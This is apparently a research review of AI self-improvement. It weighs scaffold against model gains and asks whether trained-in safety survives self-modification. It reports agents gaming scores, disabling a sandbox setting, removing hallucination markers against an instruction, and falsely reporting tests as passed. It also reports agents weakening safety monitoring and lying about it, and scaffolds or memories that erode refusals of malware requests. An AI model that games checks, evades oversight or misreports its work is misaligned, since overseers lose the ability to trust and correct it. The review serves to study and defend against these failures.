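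Newer models depend less on the scaffold. ELITE's starting agent had only a crude file editor, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it solved 64% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved a smaller share of its sample after 80 rounds and $22,000. The samples differ, and the newer model may have seen more of the answers in training. Even so, a cheap 2026 model with poor tools could probably match the 2025 agent, which had much better tools.

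Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran their whole experiment in mini-swe-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold. Claude Haiku solved 29–38% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet solved 71–75%, counting only solutions that passed every test. What the agent learned about its previous attempt made no detectable difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* scores each run on the NanoGPT speedrun by how much of a fixed gap it closes. In Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, the best run closed 39.4% with Claude Opus 4.8, 53.6% with Opus 5 and 81.7% with Fable 5. The model Kimi K3 closed 45.8% in one scaffold and 52.2% in another. Each figure is the best of several attempts, so luck plays a part, but the choice of model seems to matter more than the scaffold here.

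On programming contests, Gemini 3 Flash running in AIDE²'s evolved scaffold outscored Claude Fable 5, a far stronger model, running in the original scaffold. A scaffold seems to matter most when the task needs a long search that the original agent organises badly.

SWE-bench Verified can no longer measure these differences well. Anthropic notes that models went from low single digits to saturating SWE-bench in two years, which leaves little room for a better scaffold to raise the score. The faulty problems in OpenAI's audit also make up about 16% of the benchmark. If an agent can pass those only by luck or by remembering the answer, skill alone can earn at most about 84%, and a higher score may reflect the model's memory more than its skill.

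### Weak improvers or persistent friction

One explanation for the disappointing record is that the improvers weren't good enough. Eurisko's edits to its control code always caused bugs, and GPT-3.5 made STOP's improver worse, while GPT-4 made it better. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite a more recent example by Xue and Yang, in which a model designed its own improvement process. A strong model's process beat those designed by people, but a medium model's process did worse than them. If weak models were the main problem, old ideas could start working with better models.

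Anthropic's account of its own work supports this view. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months.

Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another Claude model, with access to the outcome of each session, judged the answers. Anthropic's best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This shows improvement from one model to the next, but not that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic picked only moments when the human had gone wrong.

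Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa argues that the rise still implies researchers are more than twice as productive. Anthropic also says that even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, "a conservative reading of our evidence still implies compounding acceleration". But compute wasn't fixed during this period. Anthropic trained several new models, and its figures don't separate Claude's contribution from that of extra hardware and people.

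The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are improving their own development, but expects progress to look more linear than exponential. He gives three reasons on Interconnects. Agents are good at improving one number at a time, but building a leading model requires balancing many. Each added agent helps less, because agents tend to have the same ideas and people can supervise only so many. Companies also still have to decide who gets the compute, which involves politics as well as research.

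Some evidence supports Lambert's second point. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared 30 agents from one model family and found tasks that none of them solved. A majority of the agents failed on 23 of the 55 tasks, so a vote would have failed there too. Lambert also recalls that AutoML caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed how he worked. AutoML is a fair precedent for automating narrow searches, but it couldn't write code or read papers, so it is a weaker precedent for language models.

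An experiment by METR (2026) supports both sides. METR gave agents large budgets to speed up the training program from the NanoGPT speedrun. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, as you would expect if the older models had failed only because they were too weak.

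But the newer models' gains also diminished quickly. METR estimated from interviews that human contributors need about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% speed-up. By its estimate, agents and people would achieve the same improvement at a budget of at most about $3,000, and beyond that people were the better investment. Most of the agents' money went on experiments, and METR thinks a better scaffold would have cut the cost without raising the best speed-up much.

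METR compares this to picking apples. Agents quickly collect the apples they can reach, so running the same agent again doesn't bring in twice as many. A better model can reach higher branches, but it eventually runs out of apples too. On this view, each new model brings a burst of progress, and progress accelerates only if each burst is bigger than the last or comes after a shorter gap.

Cunningham and colleagues expect similar "growth spurts" when AI speeds up only part of the work, because the savings run out, as they did with AlphaEvolve's kernel. An observer could easily mistake such a spurt for the start of an explosion while it lasts.

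At present the evidence fits friction better than weak improvers. Gains shrink within a run, and the best estimate of the feedback is below the threshold. The case for weak improvers rests on a strong trend across models, but that trend comes from companies that were adding compute throughout. Both explanations could be right for a while, with better models raising the limit on gains and friction slowing progress towards it.

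### What this means for a developer with little compute

Under the growth model, self-improvement is unlikely to let small developers overtake companies with far more hardware. A developer with a tenth of the compute can run a tenth as many AI researchers, so if both start with the same software, each step takes the smaller developer ten times as long.

With r = 1.3 and the figures used earlier, the larger developer would finish all its doublings in 203 days, while the smaller one would need 300 days for its first. With r = 0.7, the larger developer would improve its software 32-fold in ten months, and the smaller one would take eight years to do the same. Accelerating progress therefore makes it harder for the smaller developer to overtake the larger one, and slowing progress isn't enough to make it possible.

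The model leaves out how ideas and products spread between developers. If weak improvers are the main problem, a small developer can wait for a better base model, rent it and rerun an old self-improvement loop. But its larger rivals train those models and can use them before release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. They can also use what they discover to train the next model. Better products also bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues model this feedback loop separately because it doesn't keep compute fixed.

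If friction is the main problem, the leaders may slow down enough for others to catch up, most likely where everyone faces the same ceiling. But the others would then only match the leaders, not overtake them. The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* considers a case in which automated researchers raise a large laboratory's yearly efficiency gain only from 400% to 480%. The laboratory would still be improving quickly, with much larger data centres on the way.

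A small developer has better prospects on a narrow task that can be scored cheaply and reliably. METR's results suggest that agents are good value for the first few thousand dollars spent, and AIDE²'s evolved agent beat Weco's hand-built one on programming contests. Competitors can run the same kind of search, though, so the advantage may not last.

Another possibility is to look for algorithms that make unusually good use of small training runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers with plenty of compute have little reason to search for these, so past progress may understate how many exist. The NanoGPT speedrun has already produced one widely used method, an optimiser called Muon. The problem with this strategy is that larger developers can also adopt published methods like Muon, and they have far more compute to use them with.

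## Safeguards that self-modifying systems changed or evaded

A program that can rewrite its own code can also rewrite any safeguard in that code. Since the early 1980s, researchers have recorded several cases of this, and of systems evading a check without changing it. These systems kept whatever changes seemed to work, whereas a Gödel machine would have to prove that a change served its current goals.

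### Eurisko's protected layer

Eurisko's heuristics earned credit for valuable discoveries. H59, one of the first heuristics the program wrote for itself, soon had a score of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat couldn't see why it scored so well, so he watched it closely and found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This was objective hacking, and it could have done real damage because Eurisko, other things being equal, ran heuristics with higher scores first. False credit would have taken running time away from heuristics whose credit was legitimate.

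Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent. The heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, so they could also modify any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small amount of code in a protected layer that the rest of the program couldn't change. A layer like this can keep the rules for awarding credit intact, but the rules still depend on accurate records of which heuristic made each discovery.

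Another heuristic, which came out of what Lenat describes as a "daring but ill-advised experiment", called for deleting every heuristic that Eurisko had made. Eurisko had made this one too and, by luck, deleted it among the first, which solved the problem. It could just as well have started with its most useful discoveries.

Eurisko also damaged the Lisp system it ran on. While comparing the EQ and EQUAL tests, it identified which objects were atoms, the basic units of the language. It could then overwrite parts of them that Lisp needed to work. Lenat says it was hard to stop Eurisko from doing this once it could.

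### Limits that STOP and the AI Scientist could edit

In STOP, GPT-4 rewrote the program that called it, known as the improver. Zelikman and colleagues limited how long the improver could run and how many calls it could make, and at first they explained these limits in its prompt. But the prompt was part of the code GPT-4 was rewriting, and later versions of the improver dropped the instructions and tried to hack the objective.

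Zelikman and colleagues moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, which the improver receives from outside. The scoring function could enforce the limits regardless of the prompt, so the description only had to list them for GPT-4. One drawback they mention is that a model may attend less to limits that are separate from the code it is editing.

They also measured how often the model tried to switch off a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps a program from affecting the rest of the computer. A small fraction of the improvers that GPT-4 generated disabled the setting that controlled the sandbox. The researchers searched the text of the improvers without running them, so they counted attempts rather than escapes.

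Even a low rate of disabling the sandbox matters if a system generates a lot of code. If one improver in 200 disables the sandbox, a search that generates 1,000 improvers will produce about five that do. The search may also favor those five if code runs faster or fails less often outside the sandbox.

Lu and colleagues reported that the coding assistant in Sakana's AI Scientist occasionally changed the time limits on its experiments. Unless something outside the experiment enforced the limit, raising it would keep a slow experiment within the limit just as well as making the code faster.

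### The Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination experiment

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), sometimes faked tool use when its conversation became very long, writing out the tool call and result as ordinary text. One log shows it reporting that six unit tests had all passed, but it hadn't run anything. The fake results stayed in the conversation, and according to Sakana AI, the agent later treated them as evidence that its code had passed the tests.

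Zhang and colleagues tried using the DGM to reduce hallucinated tool calls. Their code added markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the check counted this as a hallucination, because the model was imitating a tool call. An agent got up to one point per task for avoiding hallucinations. If it avoided them completely, it could get up to one more point for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over three SWE-bench tasks, so the maximum was 2.0.

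Over the 150 rounds of the search, one agent legitimately scored 1.67, the average of full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls and then tried several remedies, such as deleting fake tool calls from the model's text. This is a reasonable partial fix because the fake results can no longer mislead the agent, even if the model keeps producing them.

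Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after two edits, but it hadn't solved the problem. It had removed the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the check could no longer find any hallucinations.

The researchers caught this because the DGM's archive records every change in an agent's ancestry. They had hidden the checking code from the agents, which made objective hacking less frequent but did not eliminate it. The agent could still edit the logging code that produced the markers, so a protected layer would have had to include both the logging and the check.

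If no one had read the changes, the hack could have spread. The DGM normally favors high-scoring agents as parents, so the agent that scored 2.0 would have had an advantage over the one that scored 1.67.

The DGM also had safeguards outside the agents' code, including a sandbox, time limits and restricted web access. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that the agents behaved harmfully or maliciously. They suggest exploring future systems with a part that agents can't modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest. Lenat did something similar with Eurisko four decades earlier.

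### Why hacking fell in AIDE²

In AIDE², an outer loop rewrites a research agent. Objective hacking became less common as the system improved itself, even though selecting for a score could have encouraged it.

Srikanth and colleagues tested for hacking on GPU kernels, a type of task that the search hadn't used. Each agent tried to make kernels run faster in an isolated test. The researchers then put the kernels into training code for three kinds of neural network. A kernel counted as hacking if it ran more than 2% faster in the isolated test but crashed during training or kept less than half of its speed-up there. For example, a kernel that was 40% faster in isolation but 10% faster in training would count.

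The hacking rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% for the agent from step 47 and 32% for the final agent. Weco's hand-built production agent also had a rate of 39%.

These percentages come from 38 combinations of a kernel and a network, so the starting agent hacked in 21 cases and the final agent in 12. If the cases are independent, the difference is about two standard errors, which is decent evidence of a real drop. The final agent hacked in only three fewer cases than the production agent, which could easily be chance.

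The measure also counts some failures that don't involve cheating. A kernel might lose its speed-up in training because the data has a different shape than in the isolated test. An agent could also lower its rate by failing to speed up kernels in the first place, though that seems unlikely for an agent that improved on other benchmarks.

Hidden evaluation is a plausible reason for the drop, because AIDE² selected rewrites by a private score that the research agent never saw. Selecting by the public score might have kept some rewrites that AIDE² rejected, along with any behaviors that raised that score without improving the work.

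The final agent's prompts also changed. When the agent asks for code, it now reminds the model that a private test will score the solution and that it should prefer robust approaches. This might have reduced hacking directly, but Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which rewrites were responsible. Researchers could test whether hidden evaluation was the cause by running the search twice, selecting on the public score in one run and the private score in the other, and comparing the hacking rates of the final agents.

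The agent could still influence the private evaluation to some extent. On one task, a single failed test case crashed the whole scoring script, and the final agent included a patch that prevented the crash. Srikanth and colleagues note that AIDE² repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. That is reassuring, but the repair could also raise the agent's grade, so selection for score would have favored it anyway.

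*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), another study from Weco, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could work towards visible tests of each feature by itself, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together.

Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but often scored much lower on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search strategy. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

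More searching didn't reliably close the gap. With OpenAI's Codex, the gap was largest when the search always kept the version with the best visible score, but the open-source agent OpenCode did better with that strategy than with a tree search. These agents were writing ordinary software, not editing themselves, but a self-improvement loop that used only visible tests would face the same problem.

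### Evaluators that drift

Some work, such as writing research papers, has no automatic test, so another language model may judge it. People may want to improve the judge along with the model that writes the papers. But if the judge's standards shift as the writing model changes, a rising score no longer means the papers are getting better.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write papers and agents that review them. A reviewer evolved by the study's baseline system accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. The baseline used a fixed evaluator to guide its search, so a reviewer can be biased towards AI-written work even without evolving alongside the writer.

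The table shows how often four AI reviewers accepted papers from the baseline's writer and from two writers that had evolved alongside their reviewers.

| Reviewer | Baseline writer | Co-evolved writer, similar search cost | Co-evolved writer, longer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist's reviewer | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Reviewer from the hyperagents work | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| Baseline's evolved reviewer | 64% | 81% | 86% |
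| Reviewer trained to resist AI-written papers | 10% | 29% | 31% |

All four reviewers preferred the co-evolved writers, which suggests that those writers improved in some way. But the reviewers disagreed widely about how many papers to accept. A laboratory relying on the baseline's reviewer would think most of its AI-written papers deserved acceptance, while the AI Scientist's reviewer would reject nearly all of them.

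The Red Queen Gödel Machine is designed to limit drift by keeping each reviewer fixed for a stretch of the search. At the end of the stretch, possible replacements compete with the reviewer on a fixed set of papers with known human decisions. If a replacement wins, the system deletes the scores that depended on the old reviewer, because the new one might have scored the same work differently.

Human decisions about human-written papers can't correct a reviewer's bias towards AI-written ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer, shown in the last row, accepted 32% of the human papers and about the same share of the co-evolved writers' papers.

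The stricter reviewer rejected too many human papers, since human reviewers had accepted half of them. It agreed with 80% of the human decisions, fewer than the lenient reviewer did. Its similar acceptance rates for human and AI-written papers don't prove that it was fair, because no human reviewed the AI-written ones. Nobody knows how many of those deserved acceptance, and some of the papers it learned to reject may have been good.

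Code reviewers had a similar problem. On a benchmark of long software tasks, only the best evolved reviewer rejected most of the code changes that failed the tests.

### Selection for score, incompetent editing and intent

A system can lose a safeguard because the search keeps any change that raises the score, even one that disables the safeguard, or because a bad edit breaks it by accident. A model might also understand what a safeguard is for and remove it on purpose.

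Selection for score explains more of these cases than any other explanation. Eurisko had no information that Lenat would object to H59, which did well because the scoring system rewarded it. The DGM's scoring gave 2.0 to the agent that removed the markers and 1.67 to the one that left them in. AIDE² fits this explanation too, since hacking became less common when the search selected on a score the agents couldn't see. STOP's missing instructions might be another example, if dropping them didn't lower the improver's score.

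Incompetent editing explains the changes that did damage and brought no benefit, such as Eurisko's edits to its own Lisp system. It probably also explains much of the gap that Zhao and colleagues found. Many of the programs had features that worked separately but didn't share data properly, and weaker models had larger gaps. If deliberate cheating were the main cause, you might expect stronger models to be better at it. GPT-4 may also have switched off STOP's sandbox through carelessness, but a search of the code's text can't show why.

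The best evidence for intent comes from the DGM. The agent removed the markers despite a clear instruction not to, and hacking was more common when agents could read the checking code. Selection favors high scores either way, so the difference suggests that the model used what it read. But the model had been asked to improve the score, and breaking a rule to do that isn't the same as intending to escape oversight. In October 2026, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

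In its code comments, the DGM agent described its change as a move to a "structured format", which is a common way to tidy up a log. That may have been the real reason or an excuse. To investigate, researchers could ask the same model to make the same improvement many times, let the markers affect the score in only half of the trials, and tell the model each time whether they do. They would need to count the edits before any selection. If the model removed the markers equally often in both halves, it was probably tidying up, but if it removed them mainly when that raised the score, the case for intent would be much stronger.

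## Whether trained-in safe behaviour survives self-modification

The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed its logging markers was editing a safeguard written in code. Other safe behaviour, such as refusing to write malware, comes from training and depends on the model's weights, which most self-editing agents can't change.

An agent can become less safe even if its model's weights don't change, because its scaffold controls what the model reads, how many times the agent queries it and which answer the agent uses. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time. If a new scaffold queries the model up to five times and uses the first answer that isn't a refusal, the agent will comply about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵) instead of 10%, assuming the answers are independent.

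In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) ran GPT-4o mini in seven hand-designed scaffolds and gave it harmful requests written to get past its training. Depending on the scaffold, 18.0% to 40.8% of its answers were safe. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a 750-task test of embodied agents in which the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did.

### Four routes to misevolution

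*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls harmful changes that nobody intended "misevolution". It studies agents that change their model's weights, their memory, their tools or their workflow (the sequence of model calls that produces an answer). The table gives some of the results for weights, memory and workflow. The malware requests are the 160 prompts in the RedCode-Gen test.

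| What changed | System | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute-Zero Coder, 7B | Malware requests refused | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | Absolute-Zero Coder, 7B | Safe answers on SALAD-Bench | 82.1% | 72.7% |
| Weights | SEAgent | Unsafe computer actions completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent | Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory | SE-Agent | Attack success rate | 0.6% | 20.6% |
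| Workflow | AFlow | Malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Workflow | AFlow | Attack success rate | 54.4% | 83.1% |

In Absolute-Zero, a model writes coding problems for itself and trains on solving them. Shao and colleagues tested four versions with 7 or 14 billion parameters, and the models behaved less safely after training in all 14 comparisons. On three general sets of harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 3 to 12 percentage points. But the starting models already gave unsafe answers to between 18% and 45% of those requests, so their safety had less room to fall than a typical chatbot's.

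SE-Agent is a coding agent that writes down strategies from its earlier attempts. It ran on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion parameters, and spent three rounds on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified. It had refused 159 of the 160 malware requests before, but refused only 87 with these notes in its prompt.

Shao and colleagues also gave leading models invented records of how customers or patients had rated earlier decisions. In more than 60% of 40 cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro copied whatever had earned high ratings, even when it was bad for the people involved. None did so without the records. The researchers wrote the records to create this temptation, so the figure doesn't show how often it would arise in practice. In a simulated customer service job lasting 100 rounds, the agent behaved steadily until about round 60, when its safety collapsed just after it received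 a high rating for an unreasonable refund.

The tool results are harder to interpret because the tests have no before-and-after comparison. Across eight models, agents that wrote a tool for one task and reused it on a more sensitive one behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular open-source projects, the best of six models refused to turn the projects into tools only 7.3% of the time. These agents were careless with code, but the tests don't show that self-improvement made them more careless.

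AFlow rearranged its model calls to score higher on short Python problems. After 20 rounds, its best workflow generated three solutions and had the model choose one. The model tended to choose the most detailed solution, which for a malware request could be the most harmful. If the model refuses 36.3% of requests on a single attempt, three independent attempts would all be refusals for only 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of requests, close to the 5.6% refusal rate that Shao and colleagues observed. The match may be partly coincidence, because a model's attempts at the same request are usually similar. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent also learned to generate up to three solutions and choose one, so seemingly harmless edits like this are a normal product of self-improvement.

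### Larger tests in 2026

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested agents with memory, using seven models. The agents did harmless web or household tasks, saved notes about them, and then received harmful requests with three of the notes in the prompt. In the main experiment, every model carried out more harmful requests with the notes than without them on all three safety tests.

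A longer prompt can change a model's behaviour by itself, so the researchers also replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. These are the percentages of 100 harmful browser tasks that succeeded:

| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
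| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the notes therefore mattered much more than their length. Most of them explained how to complete a task, and none covered when to refuse one. But people reviewed the household cases that had turned from safe to unsafe, and they attributed 18% to 39% of them, depending on the model, to notes that had corrected the format of the agent's output. The agent had been "safe" in those cases only because its plans didn't work, so some of the rise in unsafe behaviour reflects greater competence rather than less caution.

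In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) tested self-training on small models that did start with strong safety training. After 500 steps, the refusal rate on 520 harmful requests fell from 99.0% to 69.9% for Qwen3-4B, from 98.7% to 75.4% for Gemma-2-2B and from 96.2% to 72.1% for Llama-3.2-1B. They cite earlier findings that ordinary finetuning on harmless data also weakens safety. Neither their main experiments nor those of Shao and colleagues include the same amount of ordinary training as a control, so it's unclear how much of the loss is specific to self-improvement.

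In *SEABench* (2026), self-evolving agents had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 (24%) for unevolved agents over the same number of attempts. The benchmark uses stress tests to find these failures, so the difference may be smaller in ordinary use. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) covers agents that save reusable instructions, called skills, from work that includes malicious tasks. Evolution made the agents more useful in 15 of 21 combinations of agent and method, and more harmful on malicious tasks in 17. Agents saved unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, but the skills caused harm in a later session in only 15, because the agent has to find a skill and use it.

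Rosser and Foerster's results, by contrast, show no clear decline in safe behaviour. They ran three searches that selected scaffolds only for ability, and the winning scaffolds gave safe answers 39.4%, 58.0% and 43.8% of the time. The starting scaffolds in that comparison ranged from 17.8% to 55.6%.

### Selection ignores what the score leaves out

When a search keeps changes because they raise a task score, behaviour the score doesn't measure can drift. A refusal rate that starts at 99% can fall much further than it can rise. Rosser and Foerster's scaffolds started with much lower rates that could move either way, which may explain why they saw no decline.

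Selection can also make agents less cautious. Coding benchmarks rarely reward refusal, so a change that makes an agent less willing to refuse rarely lowers its score, and the score rises if the same change makes the agent more persistent.

Larger systems also leave more behaviour unmeasured. In SpecBench, by Zhao and colleagues, coding agents passed visible tests but failed hidden ones, and the largest gaps between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program.

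### How a small risk adds up over 50 edits

Suppose each accepted edit has a 98% chance of preserving some safety property, such as refusing malware requests. If the edits are independent and a lost property never comes back, then:

> probability of keeping the property after n edits = 0.98ⁿ

This gives a lineage an 82% chance of keeping the property after 10 edits and a 36% chance after 50. Half of all lineages would lose it by about the 34th edit. Only edits in an agent's own ancestry count, so a long search doesn't necessarily mean a high risk. The Darwin Gödel Machine's winning SWE-bench agent came from six edits in an 80-round run, which would give it an 89% chance of keeping the property.

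The 98% figure is invented, and real edits are unlikely to be independent. Suppose half of all lineages keep the relevant instruction in a file that no edit touches, while the other half keep it with probability 0.96 per edit. The average for the first edit is still 0.98, but after 50 edits about 56% of lineages have the property instead of 36%. If losing the property raises the score, the share is lower than 36%, because the search selects lineages that have lost it. Later edits could also restore it.

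Liu, Fu and Ho's results don't fit a constant risk either. Their models lost 15 to 20 points in the first 200 training steps and then levelled off at 70–75%. If the decline had continued at the same proportional rate, a model that fell from 97% to 80% in those 200 steps would have reached about 60% by step 500.

In this example, checking edits before accepting them would preserve the property in many more lineages. If the check rejected three-quarters of the edits that destroy the property, about 78% of lineages would still have it after 50 accepted edits.

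### Including safety in the score

The most direct remedy is to select for safety as well as ability. In AgentBreeder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes ten new scaffolds per generation, and the system groups similar ones. Within each group, it breeds from any scaffold that no other beats on safety or ability without doing worse on the other. Rosser and Foerster ran this for 20 generations on each of three ability tests: reading (DROP), general knowledge (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA). They then picked one scaffold per run, excluding any that had hacked the safety objective.

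The table compares those scaffolds with the best starting score on each measure, and these best scores may come from different scaffolds. Helpfulness is the score on TruthfulQA, a set of ordinary questions.

| Run | Safety, best start | Safety, chosen | Ability, best start | Ability, chosen | Helpfulness, best start | Helpfulness, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 40.8 | 86.0 | 78.0 | 62.0 | 87.2 | 83.6 |
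| MMLU | 40.8 | 84.4 | 81.6 | 84.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | 40.8 | 49.2 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 87.2 | 86.8 |

Rosser and Foerster report an average relative safety gain of 79.4%. The average gain in their table is about 32 points. They also conclude that ability stayed the same or improved, which is true for MMLU and GPQA. However, the two largest safety gains came with losses elsewhere. On DROP, the chosen scaffold scored 16 points below the best starting one, and the MMLU scaffold lost 11 points of helpfulness.

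The safety score was also open to objective hacking. One scaffold gave safe answers 95.2% of the time, partly by apologising and declining to help with anything outside its field. Its helpfulness score was 49.6. The helpfulness test revealed this but wasn't used to select scaffolds. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes a search that rejects safety gains achieved by giving up on tasks.

The three AgentBreeder runs cost about $600 in total, which most research groups can afford. The three that ignored safety cost $400.

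Adding safety to the score doesn't guarantee an improvement. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses secure coding as its test of safety. The agent's combined score was 43.3 before evolution. Rewriting the whole scaffold at once lowered the score to 35.0, because the new version suited only the tasks used in the search, while evolving the parts separately raised it to 58.3.

### Repairing the model, memory or workflow

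Other researchers have tried to prevent or undo the damage directly. The first three repairs in this table come from Shao and colleagues and the last from Liu, Fu and Ho.

| Repair | Measure | Before | After self-modification | With the repair | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More safety training afterwards | Safe answers (Absolute-Zero, 7B) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
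| Telling the agent that memories are only for reference | Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| A safety reminder in the choosing step | Malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |
| Anchoring internal features | Harmful requests refused (Qwen3-4B) | 99.0% | 69.9% | Over 95% | At least 86% |

The prompts require almost no compute but have a weak effect. Safety training seems to work better, although its gain of 3.25 percentage points corresponds to only 13 of 400 test prompts.

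Liu, Fu and Ho anchor a model by first breaking its internal activity down into many small features. They find the 1–2% of features that contribute most to refusals, then add a penalty during self-training for changes in how those features respond. When they switched these features off in the Llama model, its refusal rate fell from 96.2% to 48.7%, so about half of the refusals didn't depend on them. Changing random features had no consistent effect.

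With anchoring, the models gained about as much ability as they did without it. Adding a safety reward to the training instead gave less protection and reduced those gains. But at the anchoring strength the researchers recommend, the Llama model refused up to 18% of harmless requests. They give that strength as 0.8 in one place and 0.1 in another, and at 0.5 the model refused only about 90% of harmful requests. Other researchers would need to establish which setting gives both the protection and the gains in ability.

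Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added notes to the agent's memory about refusing harmful tasks. Attacks succeeded less often, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks.

### Protected code, rollback and human review

Some designs put the checks where the agent can't edit them, as Lenat did with Eurisko's protected layer. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a system that accepts edits only to the scaffold, which doesn't include the sandbox, the network limits or a scan for objective hacking. This should keep the checks intact, but they protect only the behaviour they measure. If they never include a harmful request, the agent can stop refusing such requests and still pass. A Gödel machine's proofs have the same gap, since they preserve only what counts towards its utility function.

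An archive of earlier versions lets developers roll an agent back. Shao and colleagues recommend a permanent log of every change and a tested way to restore a safe version, though they didn't test how well this works. Rollback would suit the customer service agent, whose safety collapsed within about ten rounds. Gradual losses are harder, because no single change appears to have caused them and restoring an early version also discards the improvements made since.

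Comparing each version only with its parent can miss a gradual loss of safe behaviour. If a system tolerates a two-point drop in the safety score per edit to allow for noise, an agent could lose 40 points in 20 edits without failing a check. Each new version should therefore take the same safety tests as the original agent and be compared with the original's score. The tests also need enough prompts to distinguish a real decline from noise. With 160 prompts, a fall in the refusal rate from 97% to 92% is only about two standard errors.

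People can also read each change before accepting it. Robeyns and colleagues consider human oversight a strong safeguard for SICA, which edits only its scaffold, but inadequate for systems that also update their weights. Even when only the scaffold changes, a reviewer could easily approve AFlow's three-solution workflow or SE-Agent's coding notes, since neither contains anything obviously unsafe. Review would work better if the reviewer also saw how the new version responds to harmful requests. The workload is manageable when a system accepts few changes, and AIDE² accepted only seven of 99. However, none of these experiments measured how much time reviewers need or how many bad changes they catch.

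### Stronger models and longer runs

The evidence is mixed on whether stronger base models keep their safe behaviour better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with the lowest attack rate on browser tasks and had one of the smallest rises in points. GPT-5 was the least likely to copy harmful decisions from the invented records, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, another leading model at the time, was the most likely. Qwen3-Coder, by far the largest model in the malware test, lost 45 points. All of these models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

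The runs were also short, with three rounds for SE-Agent and 20 for AFlow. In the longest memory experiment, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues followed one agent for more than 800 steps, and its attack rate rose only from about 52% to 55%. It never returned to its starting level, but the rise is small for a test with 657 cases. Liu, Fu and Ho extended anchored training to 5,000 steps and tried larger models, including one with 9 billion parameters. Refusals stayed above 95%. This result is encouraging, but anchoring requires access to the weights, which developers who rent a model don't have.

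These experiments also do not show whether a model that becomes less cautious then loses its remaining caution faster. In a system like SEAL, a less cautious model might write training data that weakens its caution further, or the decline might level off as it did in Liu, Fu and Ho's 500-step runs. Researchers could test this by training two identical copies of a model, one on data it writes entirely itself and the other on data written by the original model, and comparing how quickly each stops refusing.
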